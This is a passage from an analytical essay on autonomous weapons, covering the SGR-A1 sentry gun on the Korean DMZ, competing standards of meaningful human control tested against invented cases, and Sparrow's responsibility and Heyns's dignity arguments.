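The most cited evidence for an automatic mode is a sentence in Lin, Abney and Bekey's *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report from California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research. It states that a soldier can fire the gun manually or the robot can fire it "in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". The sentence ends a one-paragraph description of the gun in a survey of military robots. The paragraph cites no source and mentions no inspection or test, so it shows little more than that Lin, Abney and Bekey believed in 2008 that the mode existed.

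The claim that the SGR-A1 can fire without an operator may have come from Samsung, which knew the design best but was also trying to sell it. Gibson (2010), in *Should killer robots be banned?*, reported that the company openly advertised the gun's autonomy in 2006, including its ability to detect, question and fire on an intruder without an operator, and later removed the references from its website.

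The company's later statements suggest otherwise. In 2007 it insisted to *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. The same year Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told the engineering institute IEEE that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from the word "should" that the robot was able to make the decision. The word is weak evidence for this, since an engineer might say the same thing to explain why he had built a gun that could not fire without a person.

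Huh Kwang-hak, a Samsung Techwin spokesman who discussed the gun with the American military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* during the 2010 trial, was more direct. Velez-Green quotes him as saying that year that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". He was denying that the guns then on the border had an automatic mode at all. But Samsung had an interest in denying it. Velez-Green argues that neither the company nor South Korea could have admitted to such a mode after the bad press about killer robots. This makes the denial weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence that the mode existed, because a company whose gun lacked one would have said the same.

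Huh and the California report could both be right, since Huh was describing guns on trial in 2010 and the report a design from two years earlier. A machine that already finds, tracks and aims at a person needs only a signal to the trigger, which engineers can add in software or block with a lock. Samsung did work on automatic firing. The Firearm Blog noted that the company received an American patent in 2010 for an "Automatic shooting mechanism and robot", though the patent does not show what the company put into the guns on the border. According to IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, the company's sales literature for the SGR-1 called it a "remote controlled system". Press reports also use the name SGR-1 for the border gun.

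Sources disagree much less about how the army used the gun. In reports of the 2010 trial, an operator gives the order to fire. Even Human Rights Watch (2012), which was campaigning for a ban, captioned a photograph of the gun as "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" that fires if a human grants the command. South Korea told the 2015 CCW meeting that it was wary of fully autonomous weapons because of malfunctions, gaps in accountability and ethical concerns. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) later quoted that statement to a Korean university. Most likely, an automatic mode existed at some stage of the design, and soldiers on the border kept a human in the loop.

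### Who walks into the DMZ

Lin and colleagues write that the gun does not need to distinguish friend from foe, because it treats anyone who enters the DMZ as an enemy. Velez-Green defends this approach, arguing that the zone is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians, and that most North Korean refugees go around it through China, Laos and Thailand.

The password makes it hard to believe that everyone in front of the gun is an enemy. A challenge would then serve no purpose, so the designers must have expected some South Korean soldiers to be there. *군 경계 및 감시로봇 운용개념 연구*, a 2008 study of how an army would operate guard robots, calls for technologies that include equipment for identifying friend and foe.

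Not everyone else who enters the zone is hostile, either. In its account of the new gun towers, StrategyPage (2010) dated the last two North Korean incursions to four years earlier. It also described a South Korean criminal who had crossed the zone northward the previous year to escape arrest. Some North Korean defectors have walked south across it at night without anyone noticing, according to StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026). These cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that the presumption of hostility is false on an ordinary night, though it would be close to true during an invasion.

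A North Korean conscript defecting at night, in uniform and with his rifle on his back, could not know the password and would look like a commando on the infrared camera. In automatic mode, the gun could fire as soon as he came within 800 metres. An operator with a loudspeaker could tell him to put the rifle down and then watch what he did. At a walking pace of four kilometres an hour, he would need about twelve minutes to get from 800 metres to ten, so the argument that a human would respond too slowly, which is persuasive for a ship's gun facing a missile, does not apply to him.

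A soldier who surrenders in the expected way might be safer. Velez-Green reports that the gun recognises a person who drops a weapon and raises both hands, and the Human Rights Watch photograph shows it being tested with a soldier who pretends to surrender. But a wounded man may be unable to raise his arms, and Gibson thought it absurd to claim that a robot could tell whether he was holding his weapon or lying next to it. Image recognition has improved greatly since Gibson wrote in 2010, but it still depends on the person making a sign that the software's designers anticipated. Until he does, the presumption of hostility makes him a target.

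A lost civilian may have the most difficulty surrendering, because she has no weapon to drop and may not realise she is expected to surrender. If the alarm frightens her into running, her movements will look even less like surrender. Rubber bullets would reduce the harm if the gun fired them first.

Velez-Green accepts that sensors of the time could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. He relies on a supervisor to shut the gun down, remotely or by hand, after it engages the wrong person. He concedes that this would probably not save the first people it shot at, though it could prevent a massacre. Because people tend to arrive at this border alone, the shutdown may come too late to save anyone.

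He also limits his proposal to places that armies can keep empty, and rules out the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross are no military threat. Others have been less strict. Gibson noted that Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist with army funding, set most of his examples of armed robots in designated "kill zones", which included the DMZ but also villages where an army had dropped leaflets. In a village, the presumption would apply to anyone too old or ill to leave.

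### Can an automatic sentry prevent a war?

Velez-Green argues that a gun like the SGR-A1 would make war less likely, whereas campaigners often warn that autonomous weapons will make it more likely. Korea Peace Now (2020), for example, argues that replacing troops with machines makes it easier for countries to enter conflicts.

He argues that leaders often begin wars when they expect to gain something and think they have a good chance of winning, so a stronger defence makes an attack less attractive. Human sentries get tired, distracted and frightened. A gun with a human in the loop improves on them, but an operator supervising several guns could not approve every shot if attackers came in waves or at many points at once. A gun with a human on the loop would solve this problem because it would not need approval for each shot. Delay is especially dangerous in Korea because the defenders are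 thinly spread and Seoul is only 35 miles south of the zone. A fixed, short-range gun also cannot take territory, unlike a tank or a bomber.

The last point is a good answer to the campaigners, at least for border guns. It is more doubtful that the guns would strengthen the defence. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* pointed out that a company or battalion could easily destroy stationary machine-gun posts without support from tanks, artillery or aircraft. It expected the SGR-A1 to serve in a full-scale war mainly as a "sacrificial tripwire". An army marching on Seoul would shell the guns first, so it would hardly matter whether they could fire without permission. The guns would be more useful against small raids, which might be worth deterring because they can escalate.

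Velez-Green's argument about deterrence is also in tension with his explanation of Samsung's denial. A capability deters only an enemy who believes it exists, yet he holds that South Korea could not admit to having this one. Perhaps a North Korean planner who had read the press reports would assume that the gun had an automatic mode even without confirmation. But if rumours of the mode can deter an attack, South Korea gets much of the benefit without ever switching it on.

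Switching the gun on could provoke the kind of clash it was supposed to prevent if it killed a North Korean soldier who had strayed over the line or was trying to defect. Velez-Green treats mistaken shootings as a humanitarian problem and does not count them when weighing the gun's effect on deterrence.

His argument is therefore stronger for having an automatic mode than for using it every night. An operator can look at each person when people arrive one at a time, and only a mass attack would overwhelm her. South Korea could keep operators in the loop during the armistice and let commanders switch the guns to automatic if an invasion began, much as Patriot crews choose a mode based on the threat. But a surprise attack might cut the link to the guns before anyone gave the order.

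### Two similar guns, and what became of this one

The Super aEgis II, the newer Korean turret whose buyers asked for a human in the loop, is a heavier weapon. It can carry a 12.7-millimetre machine gun that hits individual targets at 2,000 metres, and its loudspeaker can deliver a warning at 3,000 metres, according to StrategyPage (2020). An operator can therefore challenge people well before they come within range, which makes more sense than asking for a password at ten metres. It is unclear whether the turret has guarded the DMZ. StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing it there under human control, but DMZ War quotes a vice-president of the manufacturer as saying only that it could well be used there.

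Israel began deploying its Sentry Tech guns in 2007, in pillboxes a few hundred metres apart along the Gaza border fence. The technology resembles the Korean gun's, but so many civilians live near the fence that an army could not plausibly presume that everyone who approaches it is a combatant. Gibson found that Israel was more emphatic than South Korea in saying that its border guns had a "man-in-the-loop".

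The present status of the SGR-A1 is uncertain. When the 2010 trial began, the defence ministry declined to give details. In 2015 Velez-Green wrote that several guns were reportedly operational. StrategyPage's 2026 article mentions armed, unmanned towers along the border, but it is poor evidence of what stands there now because it repeats much of the site's 2010 text, including the statement that the last incursions were "four years ago". More recent Korean projects have concentrated on surveillance. In 2021 Janes described a planned robot that would run along a rail at five metres per second, detect unusual movement more than a kilometre away by day, and alert a control centre or broadcast a warning.

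## What counts as human control

On the Korean border, an operator gives the order before the SGR-A1 fires. Whether this counts as human control depends on what the operator knows at that point and whether there is time to refuse.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person in a room who presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon with each press. The person is in the loop but knows nothing about the target and makes no decision about it. The United States, which disagrees with campaigners about much else, accepts this point in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW talks, where it acknowledges that an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex exercises little judgment, if any.

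Human control does not always require a person to press a button for each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count the crews of automatic defensive systems as in control because the crews set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on and can switch it off. They also count people who fire missiles that cannot be recalled after launch, provided those people understand how the missile behaves and where it fails.

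The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, asked in 2014 that human control include full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of calling off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. The objection is fair, but a rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower was looking. Being unable to call back a weapon matters more the longer it operates after the decision to use it.

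### Four test cases

Four invented cases help to separate the standards that states and campaigners have proposed.

- A quick approval: software sends an operator a map reference, the label "rocket launcher" and a button marked "approve". She does not see the picture behind the label. She approves after four seconds, and a missile destroys whatever is there.
- An empty sea lane: a patrol aircraft finds no vessels in a shipping lane or within ten kilometres of it. A commander then releases a munition that will search the lane for ten minutes, attack the first vessel that matches the profile of an enemy missile boat, and otherwise ditch in the sea. She cannot recall it. A merchant ship at 20 knots covers about six kilometres in ten minutes, so it cannot reach the lane in time, but a missile boat at 40 knots covers about twelve and can.
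- A short veto: an air-defence battery beside an airfield fires by itself at approaching missiles and aircraft. A supervisor has three seconds to stop each shot but needs about fifteen to check whether an aircraft is friendly.
- A lost link: an operator watches an enemy howitzer through a drone's camera, sees no civilians nearby and orders an attack. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone steers itself onto the same howitzer for the last forty seconds of its flight.

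### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a response to its own government. A minister had told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", while Ministry of Defence doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" that could be legal. Because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, as the group pointed out, a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing unless it specifies how much control.

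Article 36 set three requirements for human control. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The requirements apply to each individual attack, though one attack may include several targets.

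Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, expanded the list to four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

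They treat control as a matter of degree. It falls as the weapon becomes less predictable, as its surroundings become more complex, and as it operates over a wider area or for longer. They also allow "timely" intervention to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and it may come from another system or process instead of a person. The timer on the sea-lane munition might therefore count.

The law of war places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that a person must make the legal judgment for each attack, at the tactical level. On their reading, a general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new order.

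This depends heavily on what counts as one attack, and Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the law does not settle how far apart an attack's targets may be or how long it may last. A commander could describe a week-long search of a province as a single attack and claim to have judged it. They want the requirement of meaningful human control to prevent such broad definitions. But the requirement applies to "attacks", so it cannot do so until someone limits the area and duration of an attack.

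### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, though some American officers have thought it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an army colonel working on drone defences who mistakenly said in 2021 that policy obliged him to have a person authorise each engagement.

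The American working paper of 2018 explains the preference for "judgment" over "control". An operator can control every part of a weapon and still approve strikes without thinking. Automating basic tasks can give the operator more time to understand the situation. A machine can also serve human intentions by taking control. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. On this view, what matters is that force does what the commander intended. Even a strike on an authorised target could count as "unintended" if the two sides had agreed a ceasefire in the meantime.

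The aircraft example is less helpful for weapons than it looks. Designers can know a pilot's intention in advance because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, but a commander's intention about attacking a particular vehicle may depend on who has just walked up to it.

Human Rights Watch (2020) calls "control" the stronger and broader term. In its later review of the American directive, it says that control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Each side has identified a real failure. The operator in the quick approval can act but has no basis for a judgment, and the supervisor with the short veto may reach the right judgment twelve seconds too late.

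### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

The CCW's draft text uses both "judgement" and "control". In January 2026, the chair of the talks moved the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026).

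The move is relevant to an older disagreement that Horowitz and Scharre describe. Some people see meaningful human control as a way of complying with the existing law of war. Others see it as a separate requirement that could make a weapon illegal even if it complied with every other rule. The phrase's new position fits the second view better, but it could also fit the first, because a specific duty can simply spell out a general one.

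The term "context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, as the American wording does. Some participants in the January consultation wanted the draft to emphasise that people must always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning the selection and attack of targets. One delegation wanted a ban on systems that do not allow such control. Without such a minimum, a state could argue that almost no control is appropriate in some contexts.

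### Limits on targets, area, duration and situation

The ICRC puts more weight on what the weapon may do than on what its operator thinks. Amoroso and Tamburrini trace the ICRC's call for binding rules to a concern about the "loss of human control and judgement" in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. The ICRC proposes limits on the types of target, the area and duration of the operation, and the situations in which armed forces may use the weapon. For example, a rule might allow a munition to attack warships within an area of twenty square kilometres for ten minutes, where there are no civilians.

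Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, writes that people can control a weapon through its parameters, the environment in which it is used, and their interaction with it during use. The four limits concern either the parameters or the environment. The ICRC adds interaction by asking for supervision that leaves time to intervene.

Limits keep working when the radio fails or the operator looks away, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the user kept to them. However, they do not guarantee that the commander knows what is in the search area. Even if the area is only one square kilometre, the commander does not know whether it contains a school unless someone has looked.

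### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from an older philosophical question about when a person controls her own actions and is therefore responsible for them. They adapt an answer by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts.

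Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose the relevant fact is whether children are at the target:

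- if children were there, the system would register them and hold its fire;
- if no children were there, it would not register any, and the attack could go ahead.

A system that makes the right decision in one case may still fail this test. One image classifier did well at telling wolves from huskies in its photographs, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The people in the system count too, so a drone whose software cannot recognise children can still pass the test if an operator would see them and abort.

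The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may justly hold her responsible for those effects. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

The condition is met only if the same person understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

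On this account, a person does not always have to decide shortly before each attack, though the philosopher Peter Asaro maintains that one does. Planning may be enough if the weapon is used only where it behaves as its commander intends. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing military procedures ensure this. A commander would have to assess, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take over its software, and whether staff could shut it down at once, and an order to assess these things does not ensure that the commander can.

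Human control does not make an attack right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot spare civilians and uses it for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control. She is guilty because the attack reflects her reasons.

### How the cases come out

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the wording of each standard. The CCW verdict is the least certain because it depends heavily on what "context-appropriate" means.

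| | Quick approval | Empty sea lane | Short veto | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Fails: no adequate information | Passes | Fails if safety depends on the veto | Passes |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Little judgment in use, though the design may pass | Passes | May pass as a defensive system | Passes |
| Context-appropriate judgement and control | Probably fails | Probably passes | Unclear | Probably passes |
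| ICRC limits | Do not apply, because a person approves the attack | Passes | Fails: no time to intervene | Do not apply, because a person chose the target |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes only if other people and the software make up for the operator | Passes | Fails if the battery cannot recognise friendly aircraft | Tracing passes; tracking is weaker after the link fails |

People had more control in the sea lane and lost link cases than in the two cases where someone could still stop the attack at the last moment. Nobody could stop the attack that late in the first two, but someone had looked at the place shortly before and knew what the weapon would do there.

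The quick approval shows a weakness in standards that apply to particular kinds of weapon or to their design. The ICRC's limits are for autonomous weapons, and this missile is not one. The American rule might be satisfied if the picture were one click away, even if she never opened it, because the design would allow her to exercise judgment. Article 36's information requirement addresses the problem most directly, because it concerns what she has in front of her. The result under tracking and tracing is less obvious. If the software reliably withheld targets near civilians, and her commander understood its limits and accepted responsibility, the system could be under control, but her approval would have contributed nothing to that control.

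Control over the munition in the sea lane depends largely on its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can keep an automated car under control by giving it a separate lane, so that it never encounters cyclists. The munition likewise does not need to recognise a ferry if no ferry can reach it. The American paper similarly compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters with artillery fired at the same ground. Some risk remains because a boat's crew might try to surrender during the ten minutes, and the munition would not respond.

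The standards differ most over the short veto. The American paper says that less human involvement may be more appropriate in some defensive systems, including Patriot. It also cites studies of Patriot's accidental attacks on friendly aircraft and concludes from them that better training and procedures could prevent such mistakes. But training would not give a supervisor fifteen seconds to use the veto instead of three. The useful decision comes earlier, when an officer chooses whether to switch on automatic fire while friendly aircraft are returning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also focus on that earlier stage, because they hold that people who will depend on a system should check beforehand that it will let them do their duty, and that designers should make that check possible. Blaming the supervisor for failing to use the veto would put responsibility on the person with the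 least control.

The case of the lost link is easy to judge only while the drone stays on the howitzer the operator chose. If a bus stops beside the howitzer in the last forty seconds, the operator can't call off the strike, though an artillery shell in flight can't be called off either. If smoke hides the howitzer and the drone picks out another one, it has become an autonomous weapon, like the swarm that lost sight of its tanks, and nobody has set limits on its search.

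### The complaint about vagueness

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, meaningful human control might be no more than a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always presented the term as a way to structure debate. Roff and Moyes likewise treat "meaningful" as a sign that negotiators still have to work out what kind of control is necessary. This is a good defence of using the term in negotiations, but a soldier could not apply a rule that left the necessary control undefined. Horowitz and Scharre suggest one standard, under which people make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and use weapons that have passed suitable tests and that they know how to operate.

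The American wording has attracted the same criticism. Human Rights Watch complains that neither the 2012 directive nor the 2023 version specifies what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, says Britain's similar phrase, "context appropriate human involvement", "could mean almost anything".

The United States replies that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon, and because new technology could soon make a fixed standard obsolete. The test cases support the first reason. A rule that only required a person to approve every attack would allow the four-second approval and forbid the sea-lane munition, when it seems it should do the opposite.

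A standard can be flexible and still specify which facts matter. It could require, for example, that the longer a weapon operates without supervision, the more certain its user must be that no civilians can come within reach. Better sensors might change how a commander meets that requirement without making it obsolete. The American paper discusses many of the relevant facts, including geographic boundaries, distinctive signals and training, but it does not specify when they are sufficient for enough human judgment.

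The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, published a scenario in 2026 in which an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal officer's advice, and asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The United States requires "appropriate" levels of judgment, Britain "appropriate" oversight and NATO "appropriate" levels of judgment and care, but these phrases do not establish whether ninety seconds is enough. According to the article, Australia has not chosen between the three in published doctrine.

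## The moral arguments from dignity and responsibility

Standards for human control are based on the view that people should keep some part of the decision to kill. Philosophers disagree about why, and the reason determines which weapons a ban should cover. Some argue that someone must be answerable for every wrongful death. Others argue that a machine cannot respect the person it kills or cannot kill for the right reasons. But some hold that an army has a duty to use autonomous weapons if they reduce risk.

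### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not misidentified them. Perhaps its software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom to charge when there is no pilot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

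1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The designers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for what it does, unless they were negligent.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases premise 1 on respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing an enemy, he writes, we treat that enemy like vermin. The dead person's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without a suspect. Sparrow allows for accidents: his premise rules out only weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

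In support of premise 2, he points out that the makers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and the army then takes on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do once the children have left home.

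Premise 3 is harder to defend, because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, punishing the officer means punishing her for something she did not control.

For premise 4, Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks. These would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so an army that sent it to die instead of a soldier would still be sacrificing a person. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the idea of punishing machines more seriously, but no existing weapon comes close to meeting Sparrow's condition.

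Autonomous weapons would therefore fall between tools and persons, as Sparrow thinks child soldiers do. Children make choices that their commanders do not control, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility for them. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2018) considers this picture of the machine incoherent. In a related post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he contrasts a machine that responds to moral reasons, and so can bear responsibility, with "no killer robots, just us". The example of child soldiers suggests that something can lie between the two. But Robillard seems right about the weapons now in service. A Harpy attacks radars because engineers wrote a target profile and an officer launched the munition, and nothing in it could share the blame.

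### Is the commander answerable after all?

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against premise 3. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and armed them. Nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the people those children killed. Simpson and Müller accept that a child's act can leave a responsibility gap. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, Simpson and Müller presume, the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But Kony gave the children their weapons. Likewise, an adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes.

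This is a good reply when the commander knows, or ought to know, that the weapon is unfit for the task. It is weaker when the weapon has passed extensive tests and hardly ever attacks people who are surrendering, because sending it is then not obviously negligent.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, has an answer for that case too. He changes the example so that the drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. Its commander had ordered it to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and she was out of contact when it attacked. On his definition, she controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

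- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

She controls whether the drone goes on patrol, where it may bomb something, and so whether people in the region face that risk. She does not control whether it bombs this particular column, since the same order could have led it to another target or to none.

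Himmelreich argues that control over a risk can be enough for responsibility. Suppose a killer has two captives and operates a machine that kills one of them at random. He does not control which one dies, but this hardly excuses him. The killer has bad intentions, while the drone's commander may have good ones, so Himmelreich adds a second case. A mountain-rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to explain why she took the risk and perhaps apologise. She is answerable without being blameworthy, and Himmelreich argues that the same is true of the commander.

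Whether this satisfies premise 1 depends on what the relatives are owed. The commander can tell them why she sent the drone but not why it bombed that column. An artillery officer whose shell hits a house is in much the same position, and Sparrow does not think this makes artillery unethical. It would be odd to demand a fuller explanation from the drone's commander than from the artillery officer.

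Himmelreich doesn't say how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took. If testers told her that the drone misidentifies surrendering soldiers once in ten thousand attacks, she accepted that possibility when she launched it. He thinks the same reasoning covers a machine that goes rogue and means to kill illegitimate targets, since anyone can foresee that something may go wrong. That seems too quick, because "something may go wrong" is foreseeable for almost any action and gives the commander little idea of what she would be answering for.

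### Does every wrongful death need someone to blame?

Simpson and Müller also attack premise 1, by comparing weapons with other engineered systems. An engineer builds a bridge to a required standard, an inspector approves it, and drivers keep to the weight limit. Then a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away and kills people. The deaths are tragic, but nobody is to blame, because the resources needed to make the bridge withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

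They call the required reliability of a system its tolerance level. For some products, only statistics can show whether this level is met. If the tolerance level for a malaria drug is at most one hallucinating patient in a thousand, a single case does not show that the drug is defective. The company that sells the drug is responsible for that patient's suffering and may owe him compensation, but it is not blameworthy if it did everything morality requires.

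For autonomous weapons, public authorities would set a permitted rate of civilian deaths, engineers would build weapons to meet it, and commanders would stay within the stated limits of use. Any of them would be to blame for deaths caused by failing in their duty. But if they all did their duty and the permitted rate were one civilian for every hundred combatants attacked, nobody would be to blame for that one civilian's death.

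Simpson and Müller thus accept a gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible. Their view may be closer to Sparrow's than it seems, since Sparrow excuses accidents that are not typical of the weapon. Rare malfunctions in a weapon with fixed goals look like accidents of that kind, but the massacre of prisoners in Sparrow's original case does not, because the machine had its own reasons for it. It is hard to imagine a regulator setting a tolerable rate for such massacres, so a weapon that could revise its own goals would probably never get a licence.

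### Assigning liability beforehand

If the problem in premise 3 is that blaming the officer would be unfair, she might solve it by agreeing to take the blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does in a conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do.

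Having a general sign to accept the blame would give the victims' relatives a named person to hold accountable and, if the law required it, compensation. It would also give the general a strong reason to insist on better tests. But agreeing to take the blame for an act does not mean she did wrong, just as a mother who volunteers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime. Signing makes the arrangement fairer to the general only if she was free to refuse, which is uncertain in an organisation where people must follow orders.

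The blank cheque is more convincing if it covers liability rather than guilt. Simpson and Müller note that the law can make someone liable for every failure of a system, whether or not she is at fault, and that such a rule might do much to reduce unjust deaths. Other writers think that existing institutions can already assign much of the responsibility. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke proposes dividing it along the military chain of command, which already assigns decisions to different levels. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to legal doctrines about people who direct others to commit crimes.

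Dividing responsibility among everyone in a long chain risks leaving nobody accountable in practice. Whether that happens depends on how armies behave. An article publicised by Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how real militaries assign responsibility and to the incentives their commanders face. An army that seldom prosecutes its officers for ordinary war crimes is unlikely to prosecute them for war crimes involving autonomous drones.

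The public debate often conflates this practical problem with Sparrow's. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) warns that without meaningful human control there is no clear indication of who is responsible. Better records and clearly assigned duties could do much to reduce that uncertainty. Sparrow, however, claims that nobody would qualify as responsible even if investigators knew all the facts.

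If his argument is sound, it prohibits only weapons for whose actions no commander can be held responsible. He puts the autonomous weapons of 2007 in the same class as artillery, so Phalanx and the Harpy would remain permissible. But he also says that antipersonnel mines violate premise 1 because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. The Harpy might violate it for the same reason, since its user does not decide which radar crew it kills. The narrower reading, which permits the Harpy, fits the rest of his argument better, because that argument is about weapons that learn and choose, which mines do not.

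Having a human in the loop would not always avoid the prohibition. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses artificial intelligence to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot has seconds to decide, it is doubtful that he is responsible for the result, even though he fired the missile himself.

### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a South African human-rights lawyer, raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Stop Killer Robots' *In Memoriam Christof Heyns* describes his view that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death.

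Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates two questions. One is whether machines can select targets as lawfully as people do. The other is whether they should kill people even if they can. Better technology may answer the first, but Heyns thinks the answer to the second is still no, even if the machines outperform humans and could save many lives. The argument can be set out like this:

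1. A killing respects the victim's dignity only if whoever decides on it can grasp the value of the victim's life.
2. A machine cannot grasp the value of a life.
3. When a weapon operates without meaningful human control, the machine decides whom to kill.
4. So such a weapon violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if they are lawful targets.

Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, describes several versions of the argument from dignity. Heyns emphasises what happens to the victim, who becomes an object to destroy and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. He adds that the people in whose name the machine kills lose their own chance to act morally. Peter Asaro emphasises the killer's duties. He argues that justice requires a person to consider the evidence, consider other interpretations of it, and reach an informed opinion before taking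 a life.

Few people would dispute premise 2 for present machines. The difficulties are in premises 1 and 3.

### Artillery, mines and a cruel soldier

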